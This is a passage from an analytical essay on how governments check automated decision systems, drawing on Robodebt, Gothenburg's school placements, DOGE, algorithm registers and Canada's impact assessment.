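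The second condition is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that officials can check a system without understanding its mechanism by comparing its inputs with its outputs, and that this is feasible as long as laws and decisions remain readable. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether officials can do this. In their example, a system highlights disputed points in two documents, and a reader can see whether it has found them. A fraud score is just as readable, but nothing in the file shows whether 0.8 was the right score, and nobody investigates most of the low scores. An agency can verify such a system only by investigating a sample of cases, so meeting the condition requires much the same evidence that Green demands.

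### Presence or proof

Green found in 2022 that no policy required an agency to test a system together with the people who would use it before putting it into use. The main current and forthcoming rules go only part of the way towards requiring such tests.

| Rule | What it requires of human review | Evidence that the review works |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone takes part in the decision, or a legal exception applies | None specified |
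| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, or a human on request | None specified |
| Canada's directive (2021 text) | A human makes the final high-impact decision | None specified for the reviewer |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can "effectively" oversee | Implied, but with no measure or test |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent, trained and supported reviewers with authority | Their qualifications, not how many errors they catch |
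| Green's proposal | Whatever role the tests support | Experiments before use and monitoring afterwards |

After the SCHUFA ruling, an agency that wants to avoid Article 22 may have to show that its officials do more than follow the score, but it would not have to show that they improve on it. Article 14 could require stronger evidence that human oversight works. A regulator could reasonably say that people who miss most of a system's errors are not overseeing it effectively, and the unfinished technical standards could require providers to report how many planted errors typical users catch. However, the industry helps to write these standards, a problem Sanchez-Graells warned about with standards in procurement.

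## When avoiding scrutiny is convenient or intended

An agency that plants errors to test its reviewers may find, for example, that they catch only 10 per cent of wrongful refusals. It would then have to reopen old cases, explain the result to the minister and perhaps switch the system off. It can avoid all this by not running the test. Some agencies have the information, access and skill to check a system but don't, because they have no motive to check it or have a motive not to.

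### Why an agency may prefer not to know

Political scientists call one such motive *blame avoidance*. Voters tend to punish losses more than they reward gains, so politicians and officials often benefit more from avoiding blame for failures than from achieving something. In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood describes several ways to do this, including handing a risky decision to somebody else and following a fixed procedure so that nobody seems to have used judgement. An automated system lets officials do both, since they can blame the supplier when a result is wrong and truthfully say they treated everyone the same way.

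Money can be a stronger motive. Governments often count a system's savings in the budget before it has saved anything, and then spend the money elsewhere. Suppose a ministry has promised savings of £300 million, and an analyst suspects that a third of the debts behind that figure are wrong. A review would cost perhaps £2 million, but it might leave a gap of £100 million for the minister to fill by cutting something else. The official who asks for the review has to be ready to discuss that gap. The Dutch tax authority was under similar pressure, because its fraud detection had to pay for itself.

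A minister who has spent a year attacking welfare cheats will also find it awkward to announce that most of the suspects were honest. A calculation helps the minister because it looks neutral. Critics seem to be disputing the arithmetic, when they actually object to a choice somebody made before the calculation began.

### Inattention, wilful ignorance and deliberate capture

People can act on any of these motives without lying, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what went wrong. It helps to distinguish three explanations.

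| | What the people in charge knew | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inattention** | They had no particular reason to suspect a fault, or missed the reason they had | Warnings went to the wrong desk, and officials acted once one reached them |
| **Wilful ignorance** | They suspected a fault and avoided finding out | Someone stopped a review, left advice in draft or told staff not to put things in writing |
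| **Deliberate capture** | They knew that a check would obstruct them and disabled it | Someone gave a checker false information, destroyed records or removed the people who did the checking |

The best evidence is usually what people did after a warning, because all three look alike before one. It also helps to compare how the agency handles complaints with how it handles other paperwork. An agency that loses all its paperwork is probably just disorganised, but losing only the complaints calls for an explanation. A motive is weak evidence by itself, since almost every agency would prefer good news. An organisation can also contain all three at once, as Australia's Department of Human Services did.

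### How Robodebt created debts

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight, and the law set their payment for each fortnight separately. The tax office had their income for the whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019, Human Services divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and treated any excess over what the person had reported as a possible overpayment.

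Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight she was on benefits. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would have cut her payment by A$450, so the system calculates a debt of 13 times that, A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

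The sum would be right for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing. The welfare researcher Peter Whiteford points out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that this had long been common knowledge.

Human Services invited people to correct the figures and demanded the money if they didn't, so silence counted against them, as it did in Michigan. Staff had used averaging before, but only as a last resort, after a compliance officer had looked for payslips and other evidence. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department could manage fewer than 30,000 such investigations a year. The new plan called for about 867,000 over three years, roughly ten times the yearly rate, without a matching increase in staff. The forecast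 saving of A$1.2 billion depended on averaging automatically whenever somebody failed to reply, as 60 per cent of people did in the pilot.

A careful investigation of each case would therefore have destroyed the business case. Officials could not fix the error and keep the savings.

### The warnings before approval

A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. Its lawyers advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

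Even so, by February 2015 Social Services had told Human Services that the plan needed a change in the law. This was unwelcome because senior officials generally believed a proposal was less likely to go ahead if it had to pass the Senate. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, set the condition that the government could not change how it calculated income without new legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the responsible manager at Human Services, told two of Wilson's colleagues that the plan would not involve averaging. He then amended the proposal to match what he had told them, but the plan still involved averaging.

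The cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 proposals in the social services budget. Its members worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance and seldom looked closely at the attachments.

The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had deliberately misled Social Services, which it classed as serious corrupt conduct. It was less sure that he meant to mislead the cabinet committee. Two of his colleagues honestly believed that averaging the income of people who didn't reply was the same in principle as the old last resort, and he may have come to believe it too. The Commission describes the branch's ignorance of the law as "profound", and says a superior bullied staff until few dared to bring her bad news.

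### The warnings after launch

By the end of 2016 the press was full of complaints about the system, and Human Services paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with the rollout. The department's chief counsel recommended a full review by outside lawyers, but the official in charge of the scheme effectively rejected the idea. The Anti-Corruption Commission thinks the chief counsel probably sensed that this official didn't want such a recommendation because she feared that commissioning outside advice would discredit her with the minister. Rejecting the review was close to a textbook case of wilful ignorance, because all the review could do was give the department information.

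The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was also looking into the scheme. Wilson had accepted the scheme in 2015 on the assurance that it would not use averaging, but later learned that it did. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that she did not tell the Ombudsman this and deliberately misled the investigation, which was also serious corrupt conduct. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law. The chief counsel at Human Services later testified that after reading this report she "felt the issue had been addressed and resolved".

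Anyone who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsidered government decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts had no legal basis. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reports his finding that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt. The Anti-Corruption Commission explains the underlying principle that someone who applies for a benefit has to satisfy the official that they qualify, but an official who wants to take money back has to be satisfied that the person was *not* entitled to it. A person's failure to answer a letter doesn't show that they weren't entitled to the money.

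Human Services did not appeal these decisions or change the scheme. Bill Shorten, who was a minister in the next government and not a neutral source, told parliament that the Royal Commission had counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt (Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). A successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and everyone else kept receiving letters. In *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023), Carney writes that such appeals corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts.

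Inattention may not fully explain this. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch testified that she had not read the key ruling or the 2014 legal advice. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other work, but they didn't need to study every decision closely to notice that the department kept losing on the same point.

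Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, said that the department normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. It didn't appeal these rulings. An appeal would have moved the case to the tribunal's second tier, where the decision would have become public. By not appealing, the government avoided that publicity, according to the Royal Commission's findings reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. This doesn't prove that anyone decided against appealing for that reason, but poor filing can't easily explain why the department didn't follow its usual practice in these particular cases.

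The scheme continued for another two and a half years. It stopped in November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

### What the inquiries found, and who paid

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the final settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Beach also notes many documented deaths connected with the debts.

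The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal, and described dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis (Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023)). The Goulburn Post reports that the commission also found that the minister Alan Tudge had used the media to discourage criticism, and that Christian Porter, also a minister, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it held. Evidence before the inquiry also showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, contrary to the impression ministers had given.

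The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would make it harder for officials to avoid knowing about legal problems. It said that proposals to cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that the department should have a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-tier decisions on social security, so that the department could no longer lose these cases without the public being able to find out.

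Holmes referred six people to the Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission first declined to investigate, then reconsidered after its inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had acted corruptly. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who sponsored the proposal and later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services. It recommended no prosecutions because key admissions from its hearings were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

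The two inquiries sometimes interpreted the same events differently. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a nearly finished report, which the department then paid for in full. The Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, and none of the eight documents it received contained one. It also argued that a senior official with a long and clean record was unlikely to risk her career to get an unlawful scheme adopted when exposure was likely. That argument is persuasive about lying but less so about failing to ask a question, which is safer and leaves little trace. Robodebt also does not suggest that exposure comes quickly.

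Disciplinary penalties were modest. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) describes a separate inquiry that examined 16 people and found that 12 had broken the public service code a total of 97 times. Ransley's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code* reports that the 12 included Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon. Only the four who still worked for the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. The others had retired or resigned, and there was no framework for punishing them.

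The government promised to refund what it had taken and distributed about A$112 million from a first settlement in 2022. Evidence from the Royal Commission then allowed the claimants to reopen the case and add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which means that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, including A$35 million for the company that funded the case. The broadcaster SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, so the remainder averages roughly A$3,500 each. The parties settled, so no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim.

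A scheme meant to save A$1.2 billion has led to A$587 million in compensation, on top of the refunds. Most of the officials who could have stopped it early had left their roles by the time the government had to pay, which is a large part of why stopping it had seemed so unattractive.

### The Gothenburg school placements

In 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to schools based on their preferences and how far away they lived. The algorithm measured distance in a straight line, although a wide river divides the city. It would treat a school 1 kilometre away across the river as closer than one 2 kilometres away on the child's side, even if the nearest bridge made the journey across 9 kilometres long. Hundreds of children got places at schools that were hard to reach.

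Parents noticed the error at once because they knew where the bridges were. The city handled their complaints as individual appeals. A family that appealed might get a better place, but its appeal did not prompt anyone to recalculate the distances for other children. The school year began with most placements unchanged. The city's auditors later confirmed that the distances were wrong.

Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose child was affected, asked the administrative court to review the legality of the placements as a whole. The city replied that the algorithm was only a support tool and did not hand over the code or technical documentation. The court left it to her to prove that the system had produced unlawful decisions. She could show what had happened to particular children but not why, because the city held the code, and she lost the case. Subpostmasters trying to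 challenge Horizon had faced much the same problem.

Requiring a challenger to prove her case is sensible when both sides have access to the evidence. Here, the rule let the city benefit from saying little. Once she had produced a plausible pattern of errors, a court could have required the city to show how the system measured distance, just as Carney expected the Australian government to prove the debts it claimed. The court could have done this without presuming every algorithm unlawful, and a city that kept proper records could have answered quickly.

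Kronblad and two colleagues developed their model of "organizational ignoring" from this school case, which SCDI summarises. In Gothenburg, the school administration dealt with each complaint without examining the algorithm. The court then examined the case without requiring the city to explain the algorithm. As a result, nobody officially looked into a simple mistake about distance that a parent could have explained with a map.

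Kronblad was a litigant as well as an author of the study, so readers should allow for her interest in the outcome. A study of one city also cannot show how common the pattern is. But the model also fits Robodebt, where officials settled or lost hundreds of cases without changing the calculation. Whether Gothenburg's officials were inattentive or wilfully ignorant depends on what they did once they understood the pattern. Handling early complaints one by one is ordinary routine, but withholding the documentation in court is harder to excuse as routine.

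### The Department of Government Efficiency

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) is a better test of intended capture, because its founders announced that they meant to take control of federal computer systems. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and software. Kalema describes how each agency had to set up a team of at least four, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Elon Musk, whose companies hold large federal contracts, was DOGE's public face until May.

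Within weeks its staff had access to Treasury payment systems, federal personnel files and Social Security records. Treasury officials told a court that one engineer had briefly and mistakenly received permission to alter a payment database that he should only have been able to read. They said he had not used the permission.

Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the department could cancel. ProPublica examined the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether it was "munchable", meaning dispensable. The price and the details of the work often come later in the document. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only about $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 as munchable, and the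 department cancelled at least two dozen of those. Officials said staff had reviewed every decision, and Lavingia said nobody should simply run his code and do what it recommended.

The tool was carelessly made, but its author discussed its flaws openly rather than hiding them. The cuts to the government's own technology teams are stronger evidence of capture. On 1 March 2025 the administration abolished 18F, a unit of about 90 people that built software for agencies and advised them on buying it. The former US Digital Service, now DOGE, dismissed dozens of its existing staff, and 21 others resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems. These were some of the people best able to judge what the newcomers were doing. Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, in his first week. A federal judge ruled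 in September that he had broken the law by dismissing them, but did not reinstate them.

DOGE's defenders have a serious case. Voters elect the president, not the officials who guard databases, and a president who cannot see inside agencies can hardly answer for them. Federal auditors estimated that agencies made $162 billion in improper payments in 2024 (some were paperwork errors, not fraud), and separate databases make such payments harder to find. Many federal systems are also decades old. An administration that sends engineers into agencies could even claim to be curing techno-blindness, since the new team could read code that many of the managers it displaced could not.

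In spring 2025 a judge in Maryland barred DOGE from most personal data at the Social Security Administration, calling its work there a "fishing expedition". The Supreme Court suspended that order on 6 June, and in August an appeals court lifted similar restrictions at three other agencies. These rulings concerned what DOGE could do while the cases continued and did not establish that it had handled the data properly.

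Later disclosures suggest that it sometimes had not. In August 2025 the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database covering almost every American to a cloud server without independent security controls. The agency denied that anyone had compromised the data. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the Maryland court, saying that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an unapproved outside server. The agency could not establish exactly what they had put there or whether it was still there. One team member had also signed an agreement to share data with a political group looking for evidence of voter fraud.

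The loss of an effective check is clearest in that filing, because the agency legally in charge of the records could not reconstruct what people inside it had done with them. It is harder to prove that anyone intended to disable the check. The January 2025 order shows an intention to gain control, but an elected government may have that intention without meaning to disable a check. Dismissing the inspectors general and closing the technical teams removed people who could have checked, but the administration gave other reasons for both, mainly cost and loyalty to the president's programme. Investigators could learn more from access logs, messages about why particular staff had to leave, and evidence of whether anyone warned DOGE's leaders about the outside server and what they did next. Some of the people they would need to question have scattered. The head of the federal personnel office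 said in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, eight months before its term was due to end, and many of its staff had moved to other government jobs.

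## Registers, impact assessments and record-keeping

The Social Security Administration could not establish what DOGE staff had put on an outside server because it lacked a record that somebody should have made at the time. Governments now try to create such records before anything goes wrong. An *algorithm register* is a public list of the automated systems a government uses, with a description of each. An *impact assessment* is an agency's structured examination of a system's likely effects and risks, made before or during use. Both draw on everyday record-keeping, which includes automatic software logs and notes on how a system was built and tested.

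These tools supply information, which is only one of the five things an official needs. Someone with the power to act still has to read the record and recognise a fault in it. Their usefulness therefore depends on who fills in the form, which questions it includes, who reads it and what happens after a bad answer.

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, distinguish reactive transparency, in which a government answers requests for information, from proactive transparency, in which it publishes information unprompted. Registers are proactive, and they make requests easier because people can't ask for documents about a system they have never heard of. But people may not know to check a register. In one of the paper's examples, a Chilean family finds a school through a government chatbot and gets a place through an assignment algorithm. Another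 system may then flag the child as likely to drop out. A 2016 French law requires any individual decision based on an algorithm to carry a notice disclosing this, which informs people more directly than a register does.

The updated edition of GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) counts 83 repositories of public algorithms worldwide. In *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026) compared 27 transparency initiatives and found that many focus on North America and Europe. The authorities that supervise data protection and access to information should be among a register's most expert readers, but according to the same paper, they often lack the mandate or the staff to monitor governments' use of AI.

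### Four official lists

The British, Dutch, American and EU schemes all rely on the agency that uses a system to describe it.

| | What the agency must describe | What follows from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| **UK recording standard** | Who is responsible, what the tool does, its risks and how the agency reduces them | Nothing automatic |
| **Dutch algorithm register** | The algorithm's purpose, how it works and whom to contact | Nothing automatic |
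| **US federal inventory** | The purpose and stage of each AI use, and whether it is "high-impact" | The agency must test and monitor high-impact uses or stop them, unless it grants itself a waiver |
| **EU AI Act** | Each high-risk system in use, the people it affects, the possible harms and the plans for oversight and complaints | The agency must notify a regulator but does not need its approval |

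Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. By May 2025 its public repository held 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government then promised to publish a record of every relevant tool by the end of the year. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the government kept this promise and had published 125 records. A later, undated count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* found 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

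Coverage reached 100 per cent by the government's own measure, but the promise covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it left out the public bodies attached to those departments. If staff don't realise that a photo-matching tool contains face recognition, they will leave it out of both the register and the total used to measure the register's coverage. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector, including councils, to publish records. It also lets organisations withhold information that could harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people game the system. Some of these exemptions are reasonable, but they cover fraud detection and policing, where a mistake can do great harm.

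The Dutch register is about ten times as large, with over 1,300 algorithms, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Its size is a poor measure of the Dutch government's openness, because the register is open to municipalities and includes simple algorithms as well as AI. If 50 towns each list the same parking software, they add 50 entries. Nobody has a reliable total of Dutch public algorithms to compare it with. The OECD names three members that oblige agencies to list their AI uses centrally (Australia, Canada and Estonia), and the Netherlands is not one of them. In 2024 the Dutch national auditors found that only about 5 per cent of the AI systems they had counted in central government were in the register.

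American agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, and the 2024 inventory listed about 2,100. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), an American digital rights group, reported in April that the number had risen by nearly 70 per cent in a year, which implies roughly 3,600. No one can say what share of actual uses this represents. The inventory leaves out intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department does not list its individual uses.

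The group also found inconsistent reporting, missing details and unclear risk classifications. The classifications matter most, because an agency has to test a system, assess its impact and monitor it only if the agency itself has classified it as high-impact. Officials who don't understand how much a score influences their caseworkers may classify the system as a minor aid, and the agency then doesn't have to do the assessment that might have corrected them.

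The EU's database of high-risk AI systems has no mandatory entries yet. Once the AI Act's postponed rules apply, public bodies will have to register their use of these systems and carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before first use. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what could harm those groups, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. A summary goes into the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The rules may not apply until August 2030 to systems that authorities already have, so the database could omit most older systems for years.

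Another weakness of the assessment is that the Act doesn't say how much risk is too much. An agency must send the results to a regulator, but it could honestly report that its system will wrongly flag many disabled people, describe a complaints procedure, and go ahead, unless some other law forbids it.

Little is known about whether people read these lists. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, British officials analysed published records in March 2026 to judge how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is an odd measure of success for a tool that should expose faults, because a reader who learns from a record that a system is unreliable ought to trust that system less.

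### Where the 15.8 per cent comes from

The 2023 Digital Government Index (OECD, 2024) reports that only 15.8 per cent of countries have a policy instrument, such as a law, standard or guideline, that supports public institutions in "explaining how and why they use algorithmic tools". Writers on this subject often cite the figure, which comes from a single sentence in the index.

According to the OECD's summary, the index covers 33 member countries, four candidates for membership and one partner. Six of these 38 countries is 15.8 per cent, so the figure almost certainly represents six countries. The figure describes the period from January 2020 to October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the sample omits the United States and Germany.

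In the OECD's 2025 survey, 11 of 36 members (31 per cent) had a transparency law or standard by the end of 2024, and six of those 11 also had an open register. By the OECD's comparison, the share of members with either a standard or a register rose from 7 of 33 (21 per cent) to 11 of 36.

All these figures record only whether documents exist, so a country with a guideline that nobody follows scores the same as one where every caseworker can explain why a system flagged a case. Most countries also lack the other controls in the survey. Fourteen of the 36 require a risk assessment before an agency deploys an AI system, 12 have internal committees that review its use, and 11 conduct audits afterwards.

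### Canada's assessment, step by step

Canadian federal agencies must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results, before they deploy an automated decision system. The assessment is an online questionnaire with about 65 questions on risk and about 40 on *mitigation*, the steps an agency takes to reduce the risk. Each answer carries points, and Canada links the answers to specific duties.

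Imagine that an agency wants a model to assess applications for a disability benefit. The project team answers questions such as whether the applicants are particularly vulnerable, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether its results will be hard to explain, and whether the agency could reverse the effects of a wrong decision. With invented points and a maximum of 200, the risk score might look like this:

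| Area | Points |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the project and public interest in it | 14 |
| The system and its algorithm | 18 |
| The type of decision | 8 |
| Effects on applicants | 38 |
| Source and sensitivity of the data | 26 |
| **Total** | **104 of 200 (52%)** |

The percentage determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV up to 100. At 52 per cent, the benefit model is at Level III, which means its likely impact is high.

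The team then answers the mitigation questions, such as whether it has consulted the agency's lawyers and has a documented process for testing the data for bias. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. Suppose the team earns 32 points out of 40, which is exactly 80 per cent. The risk score falls from 104 to 88.4, or 44 per cent of the maximum, and the model drops to Level II.

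The directive's 2021 text attaches quite different duties to the two levels:

| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may make it | A person must make it |
| Explanation of a refusal | If the applicant asks | With every refusal |
| Staff preparation | Documentation | Documentation and compulsory training |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | The head of the department |

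At both levels, at least one qualified outsider must review the system, so the team doesn't control the assessment alone. But with 31 mitigation points instead of 32, the model would have stayed at Level III. One answer about a process can therefore determine whether a person has to look at each disability claim, even though the model and its error rate don't change. This gives a team that knows the threshold a reason to look for one more point.

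The questions can still help. A team that has to state whether a wrong refusal is reversible may realise for the first time that it isn't, and a disability group can dispute the published answer. However, a high score doesn't prevent an agency from using a system. Even at Level IV, the agency can go ahead if the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves.

### How the demand for records changes the work

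Keeping records takes staff time. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accountability Capture* that organisations also have to rearrange their work to produce the records, and that people then change what they do because someone is recording it. They call this *accountability capture*. It differs from techno-capture, although one could contribute to the other.

The idea comes from Philip Agre, who wrote in the 1990s about workplaces that reorganised work so that computers could track it. Agre described five stages, in which an organisation breaks an activity into basic units, defines how the units fit together, gets people to work in that pattern, installs the means to record it, and studies the records and adjusts the pattern. At each stage people choose what counts as a unit, and anything they leave out goes unrecorded.

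Chappidi and colleagues illustrate this with office attendance. When employers counted visits by card swipes, some employees swiped in, had a coffee and left. Amazon then redefined a visit as at least two hours, which requires tracking when people leave as well. Something similar could easily happen in a benefits office. An agency might record how long each file stays open to prove that human review is more than a click. A caseworker under pressure could then open the file, answer emails for ten minutes and accept the score, and the log entry would look the same as one for a careful review.

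To see how common such effects are, the researchers recruited 400 people with experience of software development through Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys. They kept the first 100 who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems. These respondents came from 21 countries and many industries, including commerce and finance. Most had five years' experience or less. They answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments, which the researchers grouped by theme.

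Record-keeping was already routine, with 87 per cent of respondents saying that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Some of the other answers bear directly on whether records support a check:

| Respondents who said that | Share |
|---|---|
| record-keeping had changed their organisation | 58% |
| the organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
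| it kept records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping | 23% |
| the organisation had found problems in its records | 16% |
| outsiders had queried or challenged the records | 11% |

Of the 58 people who reported a change in their organisation, 50 thought it was for the better. Some said colleagues had become more careful and thorough. Others described staff who became depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". The most troubling comment described people who made "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and reversed them after the audit. Those records would mislead an auditor who relied on them, which is worse than knowing that there are no records.

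Employers often use records to watch staff, and this can undermine the independent judgement that oversight requires. A log of when caseworkers override a system could show an agency where the system fails, but if a manager uses it to rank staff, caseworkers have one more reason to accept the output.

Records also hold information about the people a system judges, so keeping them conflicts with privacy. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force's face recognition system that deleted the images of people it didn't recognise. Deleting the images protected those people but made it harder to test whether the system treated everyone fairly. The Dutch tax employee who deleted the nationality queries also cited data protection rules.

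The survey did not measure the financial cost of keeping records. The paper notes that detailed logging can slow a system down and fill storage quickly. For a public body, however, the largest cost may be labour. If caseworkers spend two extra minutes documenting each of 10,000 decisions a month, that adds up to about 333 hours a month, more than two people's full-time work. Those hours might be better spent investigating a random sample of the decisions.

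The survey is good evidence that these effects occur, but weak evidence of how often they occur in government. Few of the respondents' systems involved public bodies, most respondents were early in their careers, and people who take paid online surveys may differ from other staff. The 23 per cent figure is the share of respondents who knew of any resistance, not the share of employees who resist. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether organisations with more records catch more errors.

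### Have these forms ever stopped a system?

The obvious criticism of registers and assessments is that the people who fill them in are the ones who failed to see the fault. They can't report an error they don't know about, and the finished form makes the system look checked.

*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 21 empirical studies of how public bodies put principles for responsible AI into practice. In the three studies that covered impact assessments, agencies improved transparency and privacy while designing a system, but the gains faded once it was running because the organisations cared more about documentation than action. Gagua and colleagues call this a drift from proactive to symbolic compliance. They also report that Canada's directive increased transparency, but that weak enforcement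 contributed to biased testing.

Three studies are limited evidence for a general conclusion, and the Canadian finding relies on one paper from 2020, when the directive had barely taken effect. Still, one would expect this pattern when a form is due before launch and nobody asks for it again.

Australia requires federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but those that don't comply face no penalty, according to Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency*. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records that even the country's information regulator published a revised statement in October 2026 with "XXXXX" in place of the date of its last update. The slip is trivial, but it suggests that nobody read the page closely before publishing it. The revision was still useful, because the regulator had previously stated that it did not use AI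 and now listed several uses.

A more serious British case shows that an assessment can find a problem and change nothing. In February 2024 the benefits ministry analysed the fairness of a model that helps to pick out suspicious claims for advance payments, and found statistically significant disparities between groups of claimants. The ministry continued to use the model, partly on the ground that a person always makes the final decision, although human review often fails to correct such errors. The public learned of the analysis only later that year, after campaigners obtained it under freedom of information law.

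Amsterdam is the best counterexample. The city developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, hoping it would be fairer and more accurate than caseworkers. Before using the model, the city tested it for bias and found that it wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, so developers adjusted the training data. In a pilot on real applications, the adjusted model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it in November 2023.

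Assessment led Amsterdam to change this system once and then to stop it, so such exercises are not always empty. But the city learned what it needed by measuring the model's results, first on old cases and then on new ones. A questionnaire completed before the pilot could only have recorded the developers' belief that they had corrected the bias. Amsterdam was also willing to give up a project on which it had spent years. A council that represented welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check from the start, which probably made the project easier to stop.

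There are few documented cases in which a register entry alone stopped a system. Registers could still expose some faults that the officials filling them in miss, if those officials have to state plain facts as well as their opinion of the risks. An official in Gothenburg listing the risks of the school placement algorithm would probably not have mentioned the river. But if asked how the algorithm measured distance, the official would have written "in a straight line", and any parent in the city could have spotted the mistake. Similarly, Michigan's officials might have described their fraud system as low-risk because claimants could appeal. If they had been asked what happened to people who didn't reply, any benefits lawyer could have spotted the problem in their answer.

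These questions work because the person answering doesn't have to know that the answer reveals a fault. They don't help with errors that nobody intended or measured, such as the missing diabetes rule in Arkansas. Developers who believed that their formula covered diabetes would have written that it did. To catch that error, the form would have had to require the results of a test on real cases, including the number of cases, the date, and the name of someone outside the project who had checked the results.

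## Courts, audit offices and public inquiries

Even when a form requires test results on real cases, the agency's own staff fill it in. People outside the agency can demand the evidence itself, and some can have the system stopped. The lawsuits over home care in Arkansas revealed the missing diabetes rule. The Robodebt Royal Commission and the Horizon inquiry established what officials had known, which no register would have recorded.

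| | What starts it | What it can obtain | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Somebody sues | Documents and expert evidence relevant to the case | An end to a decision, a policy or a law |
| **National audit office** | Its own choice of subject | Files, data and interviews across government | Usually nothing, but it reports to parliament |
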